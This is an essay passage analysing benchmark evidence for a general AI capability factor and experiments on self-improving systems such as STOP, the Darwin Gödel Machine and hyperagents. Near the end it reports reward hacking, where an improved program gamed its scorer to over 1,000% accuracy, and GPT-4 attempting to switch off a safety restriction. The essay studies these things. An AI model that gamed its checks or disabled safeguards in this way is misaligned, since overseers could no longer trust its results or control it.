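We can't tell from the 89% whether gains in one field spread to others. If one company had built all five models one after another, the table would look the same whether it had worked only on coding or had bought more code, contracts and scans for each new model.

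### How much one factor explains

Alexander told Pinker that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores on any benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. He was citing *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which analyzed the scores of 77 models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The largest component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the largest three together explained about 97%.

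Alexander has the number right, but his wording is too strong. The 80% is a share of the variation across all the tests, and the share on any one test may be much lower. The programming test consists of short exercises, which are very different from software engineering. The models were "base" models, trained on large collections of text but not yet turned into assistants, although a separate analysis that included GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave similar results. The paper came out before companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

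Other researchers have repeated this analysis with different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and found one factor on which all ten benchmarks depended heavily. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the general factor that Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024, along with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the few models that had complete results on five well-known tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used a much more varied set of tests for *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

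| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Dozens | About half |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different statistical methods and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. Epoch's lower figure probably reflects its wider range of tests, which include video questions, computer games and research mathematics. The figure is still a large share for so many tests. Epoch also compared its components with those in random data of the same shape, and only the largest clearly stood out.

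All these results depend on which models the researchers chose. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that if nearly every model in a sample has some ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the analysis can't detect that ability because it explains no differences between the models. For example, if no model in the sample could read X-rays, we couldn't learn anything about that skill from the general factor.

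The share of variation explained by the largest component may also be falling. Krakauer divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four tests. The component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived. He suggests that a second factor may have appeared, separating models that excel at long chains of reasoning from models that excel at recall, but he accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. Even if four models had random scores on four tests, the largest component would typically explain about 60% of the variation, so we can't tell from the 64% figure whether a general factor was still there.

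### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch found some evidence of a second factor in its own data. Models score higher on this factor if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and lower if they are good at understanding video or at the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

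This factor is only borderline statistically, but it matches what outsiders believe about the companies' priorities. Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If improving at one always improved the other, the models' abilities should not have become so uneven.

A similar split remained after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics but scored 164 on the scale for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores is a real difference, but both scores are far above those of any model from two years earlier. The general factor explains most of the progress between generations, and differences of this kind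 appear mainly between models of the same generation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Alexander also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he describes as "a sort of IQ-type number for AI". It puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The formula, which comes from educational testing, appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

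expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

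Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 had about 126 points in March 2023. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

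Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain of 14 points would take a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, or from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI.

The index's formula predicts individual benchmark scores well, which is evidence for a general factor because it couldn't do so if models' abilities had little in common. Every model having a score isn't evidence for one, because the index assumes a general factor and the formula would produce a number even if the abilities were unrelated. The index can also rise without every ability rising, as the average score of the imaginary System A did.

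### Rats, primates and the meaning of g

Alexander's other evidence comes from animals. He reports that psychologists have found a g-like structure linking the cognitive abilities of rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland found one in primates, and that MacLean and colleagues found something similar in birds. He adds that more recent studies compare many species at once. Krakauer also cites evidence of g in mice. Alexander concludes that chimpanzees really are smarter than mice, and that the reason may simply be that they have more neurons.

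Pinker objected that g is a statistic about differences among people and reveals nothing about mechanism. The animal studies partly answer this objection by suggesting that g isn't unique to humans. But a factor found in rats is also a statistic about individual differences, so these studies don't identify a mechanism either.

Krakauer separates the two questions by distinguishing "psychometric g", which is the pattern in the scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that would cause the pattern. The evidence for the pattern is very strong. In people, the largest component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation, and the g that researchers extract from one set of tests has a correlation of more than 0.95 with the g from another. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and their theories imply different things about what would happen to a system that worked on only one skill:

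| Why scores might go together | What happens to law if a system works only on coding |
|---|---|
| Every ability depends on one resource, such as the speed of neurons | Nothing, unless the work also increases the resource |
| Different tests use some of the same mental processes (Thomson's sampling theory) | Law improves to the extent that it uses processes that coding has strengthened |
| Abilities help one another to develop (mutualism) | Law improves, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two are linked |

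Alexander's suggestion about neurons belongs in the top row, and computing power is the obvious equivalent for AI. Ruan and colleagues compared models from the same family, which have similar designs and training data but different sizes. Within each family, the largest component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training, so each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain in general ability.

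An AI system may be able to improve itself broadly even if gains never transfer between skills. Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing into ability, and a system could work on improving this efficiency. The evidence from these families suggests that a system that halved the computing needed for training could make the next model better at most things for the same budget. But all of these models learned from broad collections of data, so the result doesn't show that extra computing helps with a skill that the data don't cover.

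### Brilliant at some things, mediocre at others

Current models' abilities are very uneven by human standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use a computer for everyday work, up from 65.7% for its previous model. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but few people who can solve research problems in mathematics struggle with everyday computer tasks such as filling in online forms.

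Composite scores also rose less than the best individual results suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index, six points higher than its predecessor and the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

The gap is probably wider in ordinary work. Epoch gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could "not yet" automate the institute. They also reported that, in six months, the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas the quality of a graphic depends on a reader's judgement.

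Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is a general problem with benchmarks. To score answers automatically, benchmark designers have to choose tasks with clear criteria for success, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show abilities that are impressive but far below what the benchmarks suggest. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that, in research on self-improvement, the largest gains came on the tasks that were easiest to check.

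The general factor in AI test scores may be less general than it looks. Nearly all the tests that researchers analyse have answers a computer can mark, so the scores may correlate partly because the tasks are well specified. We can't infer from high correlations among such tests how well the same models negotiate a contract or choose a research problem.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet's ARC puzzles are supposed to be new to the model, so a good score should reflect the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in interactive environments whose rules it has to discover by acting.

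The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles. When it introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In July, the foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI but only 30% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI advertises a higher figure of 99.9%. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, that result came from a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own adapter and preserves the model's reasoning between actions. The 62.7% came from the standard scaffold that the foundation uses for every model, so it is the fair figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. Both scores are correct, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move can be expected to play worse, as a person would.

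Keeping the weights the same and changing only the scaffold produced a 37-point gain, which is larger than the gain from many new models. A scaffold that preserves reasoning should help on any task that takes many steps, so this kind of change could make a system better at several things at once, though the ARC scores alone can't show whether it does.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months strongly suggests that some abilities carry over to new problems, since people designed these environments to be new. But developers can write practice environments in the same style, and they rarely publish what they trained on, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better general ability to learn and how much came from practice on similar puzzles.

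### Correlation and transfer

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. They work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

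General self-improvement would be much easier in the deep world. A system could work on whatever skill it found easiest to practise, probably coding or mathematics, and improve at everything else too. In the contingent world, it would have to find or create suitable practice for every skill, and each gain would be narrow.

High correlations between benchmarks don't show whether AI abilities influence each other. Using models' rankings, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was almost as high for pairs from different subjects as for pairs from the same one. But it warns that training compute and release date inflate such figures. Some benchmarks include models from both 2019 and 2025, and the newer models beat the older ones at practically everything. Two such benchmarks would be highly correlated even if the abilities they test had never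 influenced each other.

Epoch AI finds examples of both worlds in the history of AI. AlphaGo could beat any human at Go but could do nothing else. Large language models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, soon outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, may be evidence for the contingent world. If gains in coding spread easily to accounting, a company would have less reason to buy accounting exercises. But it might still buy them if they improve accounting skills more than coding practice does, so this evidence is weak too.

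Comparing specialised models with general ones gives a few more hints. On 2 November 2023, DeepSeek released a coding model with 33 billion weights, and 01.AI released a general model with 34 billion. The coding model scores 96 on Epoch's index and the general one 117, a gap much too large to be noise. Training mainly on code evidently did not make DeepSeek's model as broadly capable as 01.AI's. However, Moonshot's coding model Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scored 150.5, almost the same as the 151.0 of the general model Moonshot had released two months earlier. Another coding model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, held the record on the index in February 2026.

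None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. The companies used different data and budgets, and OpenAI may have made its coding model by further training a general one. Coding tests also count towards the index.

Researchers could test this directly by taking two copies of a model and training one on mathematics alone, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. They would then test both copies on mathematics and on tasks with no obvious connection to it, such as reading contracts and X-rays. The average gain on the untrained tasks, divided by the gain on mathematics, gives a simple measure of transfer. The same calculation gives 7.25 divided by 16, or about 0.45, for the imaginary System B, which practised only on training code, and zero for System A.

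One such experiment wouldn't be enough, because training on mathematics might help with physics but not with negotiation, and training on coding might do the reverse. Researchers would need to repeat it for several kinds of training and report each untrained task separately, since one large gain could raise the average even if a dozen other tasks didn't improve. They would also need to know what was in the model's training data, which is the hardest part for outsiders. Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, but admits that nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a model. The companies have this information, so they are best placed to run the full experiment on their largest models. Other researchers have already run smaller versions with programs that modify themselves.

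## Experiments with systems that modify themselves

Researchers have let AI systems teach themselves games, rewrite their own scaffolds and train on their own output. These experiments are small next to what big companies do in private, but the researchers publish what each system could change, how they scored it and which parts they fixed in advance. Readers can therefore ask whether a gain came from the system's own work, and whether it carried over to other tasks, to other models or to the system's ability to improve itself.

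### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clear case of strong but narrow self-improvement. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and no other knowledge of how to play them. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are worthless. The program improves them in a loop:

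1. It plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore. The search usually settles on better moves than the network's first guess.
2. When the game ends, the rules give it a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. A training program adjusts the weights so that the network's estimate comes closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the moves that the search preferred.
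4. The next game uses the adjusted network, so the search starts from better guesses.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, though 5,000 specialised chips were generating games during that time. The fully trained version beat Stockfish 28 times in a 100-game match and never lost. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

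AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 70 million. It won because it looked at better moves, having learned by itself which ones were worth looking at. Pinker told Aaronson that scientists succeed through better search rather than faster search. AlphaZero improved the quality of its own search, at least in the setting of a game.

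However, the improvement was limited to the game being played. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Mastering chess would not have helped a copy learn shogi faster either, because every copy started from random weights. The method was fairly general, but people had designed it, and playing did not change it.

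### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models made it possible for a system to work on its own method, because they can write code and much of the method is code. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions of the code, and returns the highest-scoring version. Since the improver is also code, the researchers ran it on itself.

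To do that, they scored each candidate improver by letting it work on a set of test problems and averaging the scores of its solutions. The first improver rewrote itself to produce a second, the second rewrote itself to produce a third, and so on. The language model, the test problems and the scoring rule stayed fixed.

The test problem was a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain digits contain an odd number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. The solution is a program that learns the rule from the labelled strings and labels new ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five problems that had played no part in its development:

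| Problem | Original improver | Self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances between grids of text | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The original puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

All five scores rose, by between 1.5 and 54 points, because GPT-4 had written general strategies rather than anything specific to the ten-digit puzzle. These were ways of using a limited number of attempts, such as keeping the few best solutions found so far and trying to extend each of them. Such strategies help with almost any problem where a computer can score an attempt quickly. All five problems are of that kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improver would help with other tasks, such as drafting a contract.

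The gains also depended on the model. When Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weaker GPT-3.5, only 12% of the runs improved the score by at least 3%, and the average score got worse. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities better, but a model that writes poor code will write poor improvements to its scaffold. Zelikman and colleagues don't consider their method full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changes.

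### One loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent that could edit the code of its own scaffold, including its tools and instructions. One full loop works like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of every working agent so far, beginning with a single simple one that can only run commands and view or replace whole files. It picks an agent partly at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
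2. **Find a weakness.** A model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent attempted, then proposes one improvement. The proposal should help with programming in general, not just with that task. It might be a tool that replaces a few lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent receives the proposal in the form of an ordinary request for a new software feature. It carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
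4. **Test the child.** The child attempts ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, children that solve over 40% of these and rank among the top two agents attempt another 140.
5. **Add it to the archive.** A child that works and can still edit code goes into the archive even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

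Then the loop starts again. Zhang and colleagues ran it 80 times, which took about two weeks on one benchmark. They kept the language model, the benchmarks, the rules of the archive and the instructions for step 2 fixed.

That benchmark was SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best human-designed open-source agent whose score others had checked. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The 30.7% figure is the better estimate, because the best of 80 agents on a small set of tasks will have been partly lucky.

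Two comparisons help explain where the gains came from. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents never applied their improved skills to the code. Scores rose early and then levelled off. This is some of the experiment's best evidence for recursion, since the improved agents evidently made better changes than the original could. In the second, the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, so a bad change made the next improvement harder to find. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that always kept only the highest scorer would have missed that agent.

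Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improved scaffold was useful elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had powered the search on SWE-bench, and they swapped in other models and other tasks:

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
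| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model with the simple starting scaffold, but it solved three times as many tasks with the evolved scaffold. The evolved scaffold had therefore not simply adapted to the quirks of one model.

Transfer between benchmarks was good in one direction and weak in the other. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent may learn more from the harder tasks. Every test in the table is a programming test, so this is transfer between similar kinds of task.

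### Good programmers and good ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving themselves. This is plausible because rewriting a scaffold is a programming task, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the assumption often fails. An agent can score well on a benchmark and still produce modified versions of itself that perform worse than expected.

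Suppose that one agent solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants average 48%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 58%. A system that favours high scorers will usually choose the first agent. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), would always choose the first, because the best scorer always makes the next change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by the combined scores of its descendants. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and, through him, to the clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

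*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports a theorem from the same work. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure for every agent could do what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. The theorem describes an ideal, because a real system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already produced.

Programming skill and skill at self-improvement look almost identical in coding agents, yet researchers had to measure them separately. This gap matters for other AI systems too. A system that improves at AI research in general may not improve at every part of it, and a model with a higher benchmark score may not be better at building its successor.

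### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code. This fails outside programming, since getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the assumption. Jenny Zhang, who led the project, also co-led the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, one that does tasks and one that makes improvements. The second part can rewrite both the first part and itself, and it starts with only the instruction to modify any part of the code.

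People still fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents, in which an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working children it already has. If m is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.12. An agent that scores only 0.30 but has no children gets 0.18, so the system is more likely to choose it.

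On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The more interesting tests came from outside programming. In one, the agent read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In another, it wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. (A reward function gives the robot points for doing the right thing.) In a single run, the hyperagents improved on both:

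| System | Predicting paper decisions | Robot test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 59% | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.37 |
| Design by people | 63% | 0.35 |

The figures are medians over five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen. For the robot, the agents practised designing rewards for walking forward, and were then tested on designing rewards that would make it raise its body as high as possible. The best solution is to jump, and the hyperagents nearly always found it.

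These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The starting agent scored 0% on paper decisions, where tossing a coin would score 50%, only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain came from learning the format. The difference between the hyperagents and the version adapted by hand could also have been due to chance. The comparison is still meaningful, because the hyperagents didn't need people to adapt them.

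The most relevant experiment for general self-improvement came next. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and gave them a task they had never practised, which was to predict the grades that experts had given to solutions of Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes improvements, let it work on the part that does tasks for 50 rounds, and measured the gain. They also tried carrying over only one part of the hyperagent:

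| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that does tasks | 10 points |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The evolved hyperagents scored 0% when first tested on mathematics. Their skill at judging papers and training robots did not transfer, but their skill at improving did. During the earlier runs they had written a program that tracked which changes raised their scores, and built a memory that recorded why some changes had failed. These tools are useful for improving at almost anything, which is probably why they carried over. AlphaZero's skill at shogi would likewise not help it play Go, but AlphaZero had no such tools to carry over, since it used the same fixed method for every game.

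This is about as close as any published experiment comes to Chollet's distinction between having skills and being good at acquiring them. The hyperagents did end up with three separate gadgets for doing tasks, as Pinker could point out, but the same improver built the third much faster because of what it had learned while building the first two.

The experiment was small, and the researchers tested the transfer on only one new task. The starting agent again failed there because of its output format, so some of the advantage may come from the experienced improvers being better at noticing and fixing that kind of fault. When Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience helped them improve sooner, but there is no good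 evidence that it helped them improve more in the end. The researchers say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Training on self-made examples

None of the scaffold experiments changes the model's weights. In systems that do train on their own output, the model usually attempts many problems, a checker discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Eric Zelikman had earlier helped develop a version of this method called STaR, with which models learned to solve harder problems from their own successful reasoning.

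A model can also supply its own training problems. Zelikman and colleagues mention an experiment in which a language model wrote new programming problems and then trained on them. Chen and colleagues describe self-play loops that start with only a base model and no outside examples. Other methods, including the self-adapting language models that Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, update a model's weights with data the model generated.

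When a model trains on its own answers, the quality of the training data depends on how those answers are checked. Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard problems and gets 200 right. A perfect checker keeps only those 200, so the model trains on correct solutions even though most of its answers were wrong. If the checker is instead another model that accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it keeps 180 right answers and 320 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of the new training data are mistakes. Some researchers have replaced the checker with a vote, training the model on the answer it gives most often. This works when the model is usually right, but it reinforces the error when the most common answer is wrong.

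This fits Chen and colleagues' finding across the literature that gains are largest where checking is most reliable. They add that models that reward themselves learn to exploit the weaknesses of their own judgement. They also cite an influential finding by Huang and others that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes makes their answers worse. These failures are what one would expect from the formal results about systems that learn only from themselves.

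Another advantage of well-specified tasks is that a system can create an endless supply of them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a disagreement about how far this advantage will extend. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that an AI system that can quickly learn law, computer games and drug discovery from digital practice will have found an efficient way of learning, and would then need only a little human data in each new field. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that AI research consists of many skills that take real experience to learn, such as choosing good experiments, and that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

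The hyperagents give Davidson some support, since what they learned about improving in two fields helped in a third. But people had already prepared a scored set of tasks in that third field, which is the part Reed worries about. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. For example, to build an environment for defending against attacks on AI systems, his company needs people who are good at attacking them. A system could become very good at learning from practice and still be unable to do legal work until someone could tell it which of its contracts were good.

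### Six days on an open research question

For a system that is supposed to help build its successors, research is the most important task without a reliable checker. Agents have already beaten human experts at narrow research tasks whose results a program can measure, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents perform when success cannot be reduced to a number.

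The researchers running the experiment found two groups who had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper but not the paper itself, so it couldn't look up the answer. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold, had $3,000 to spend on running the model, a computer, internet access and credit for experiments on specialised chips. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

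The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, rented and repaired computers, and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Eleven answered, and nine of them wrongly expected that they would.

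The agents failed at judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the original authors, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped the hypotheses when the first results were disappointing. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for running the model. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats to their conclusions instead of designing better experiments. One human reviewer called it "a huge leap" for an agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

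This split could stall Chalmers's argument. If the capacity that amplifies itself is skill at AI research, it has at least two components. The agents were strong in the one that the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems improve, but weak in the one that those systems don't measure. A company could still benefit greatly from such agents by having people choose the experiments and the agents run them.

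The study covered only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the question. Repeating one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold produced most of the same failures, so the result was probably not specific to one model. But both questions came from papers aimed at a top conference. Much of the work that improves AI systems may be more routine, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it requires this kind of originality. They also plan to test newer models. The study is good evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026, but it gives little reason to infer a lasting limit.

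### What a fixed scorer leaves untested

These experiments show that narrow self-improvement is possible. AlphaZero alone would show this, and people who share Pinker's view can accept it. The evidence for general self-improvement is weaker. An improved scaffold helps with similar tasks and with other models, and the hyperagents' skill at making improvements carried over to one very different task. But unlike the imaginary System B, none of these systems got better at tasks as different as those involving X-rays and contracts without practising them.

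The evidence for recursion is stronger than one might expect, since later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents made better changes than the original versions could. But with the model frozen, a scaffold can only bring out abilities the model already has, so the gains should eventually stop. To show that recursion can go further, a system would have to improve its scaffold, use it to train a better model, and repeat the process with that model, which costs far more than university researchers can usually spend.

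In every experiment, people set a fixed measure of success, and a system could find any flaws in it. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a scoring formula for answers in a particular layout. One of the improved programs returned them in another, and the formula gave an accuracy of over 1,000%. GPT-4 also tried to switch off a safety restriction in 0.42% of its 10,000 attempts at improving the program, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. Jenny Zhang's team did not let the hyperagents change the scoring, partly to prevent such behavior. That was sensible, but it means we don't know whether a system that could revise its own standards would improve them or just make them easier to meet.

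Some scorers are also poor guides to what people want. The hyperagents learned to predict conference reviewers' decisions, which is not the same as recognising good research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An agent that agreed with one committee 71% of the time might therefore be predicting its decisions almost as well as the other committee would. It would have little left to learn from that scorer, even if it still had much to learn about research.

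With a good automatic judge of research, a system could practise research much as AlphaZero practised chess. Kirgis and colleagues found slight evidence that such a judge is possible. Their reviewing program rejected every draft the agents submitted over fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well.

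## What AI companies report about models that help build their successors

Unlike most researchers, AI companies can afford to train a large new model with the old one's help. Since 2025 they have published figures on how much their models contribute to building their successors. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, so it matters how they defined each one.

### AlphaEvolve and a faster kernel

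AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, is the easiest case to trace. It resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it improves whatever program a user gives it instead of its own scaffold. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a run goes roughly like this:

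1. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program, together with an evaluator that gives any attempted solution a score.
2. The system picks some of its better programs and asks a language model to alter them.
3. It compiles the altered programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It keeps the correct programs with the highest scores and returns to step 2.

Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve agent to speed up a kernel, a small routine that a larger program runs over and over. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during the training of Gemini, the family of language models that powers AlphaEvolve. The agent found a better way to split each multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind says that tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

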